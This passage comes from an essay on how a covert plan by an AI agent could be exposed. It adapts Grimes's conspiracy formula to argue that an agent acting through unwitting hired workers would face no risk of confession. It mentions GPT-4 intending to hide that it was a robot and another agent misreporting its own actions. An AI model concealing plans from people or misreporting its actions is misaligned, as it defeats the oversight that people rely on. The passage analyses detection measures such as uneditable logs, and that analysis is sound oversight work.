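
Grimes also excludes from *N* anyone without adequate knowledge of the deception, so the formula covers Karnofsky's human allies but not a mover who doesn't know that moving a shelf is part of a plan. If an AI agent worked entirely through unwitting workers, *N* would be zero, and so would the formula's chance of exposure, however many people the agent hired.

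The plan could still be discovered, but only by some means other than a confession. A worker might notice something odd about the job, or software might compare two orders and detect that together they closed both doors. Adding workers to the plan would raise the chance of discovery only if some of them could see that something was wrong, or if their orders were in the same register.

The AI agent itself does know the plan, and nobody has estimated *p* for software. The agent may give the plan away, since many agents write out their reasoning before they act. ARC Evals could read in the transcript that GPT-4 intended to hide that it was a robot. But such records help only if they are accurate and somebody reads them. GPT-6.1 Astra did poorly at reporting its own actions, which is a reason to keep a separate log of every order in a system that the agent can't edit.
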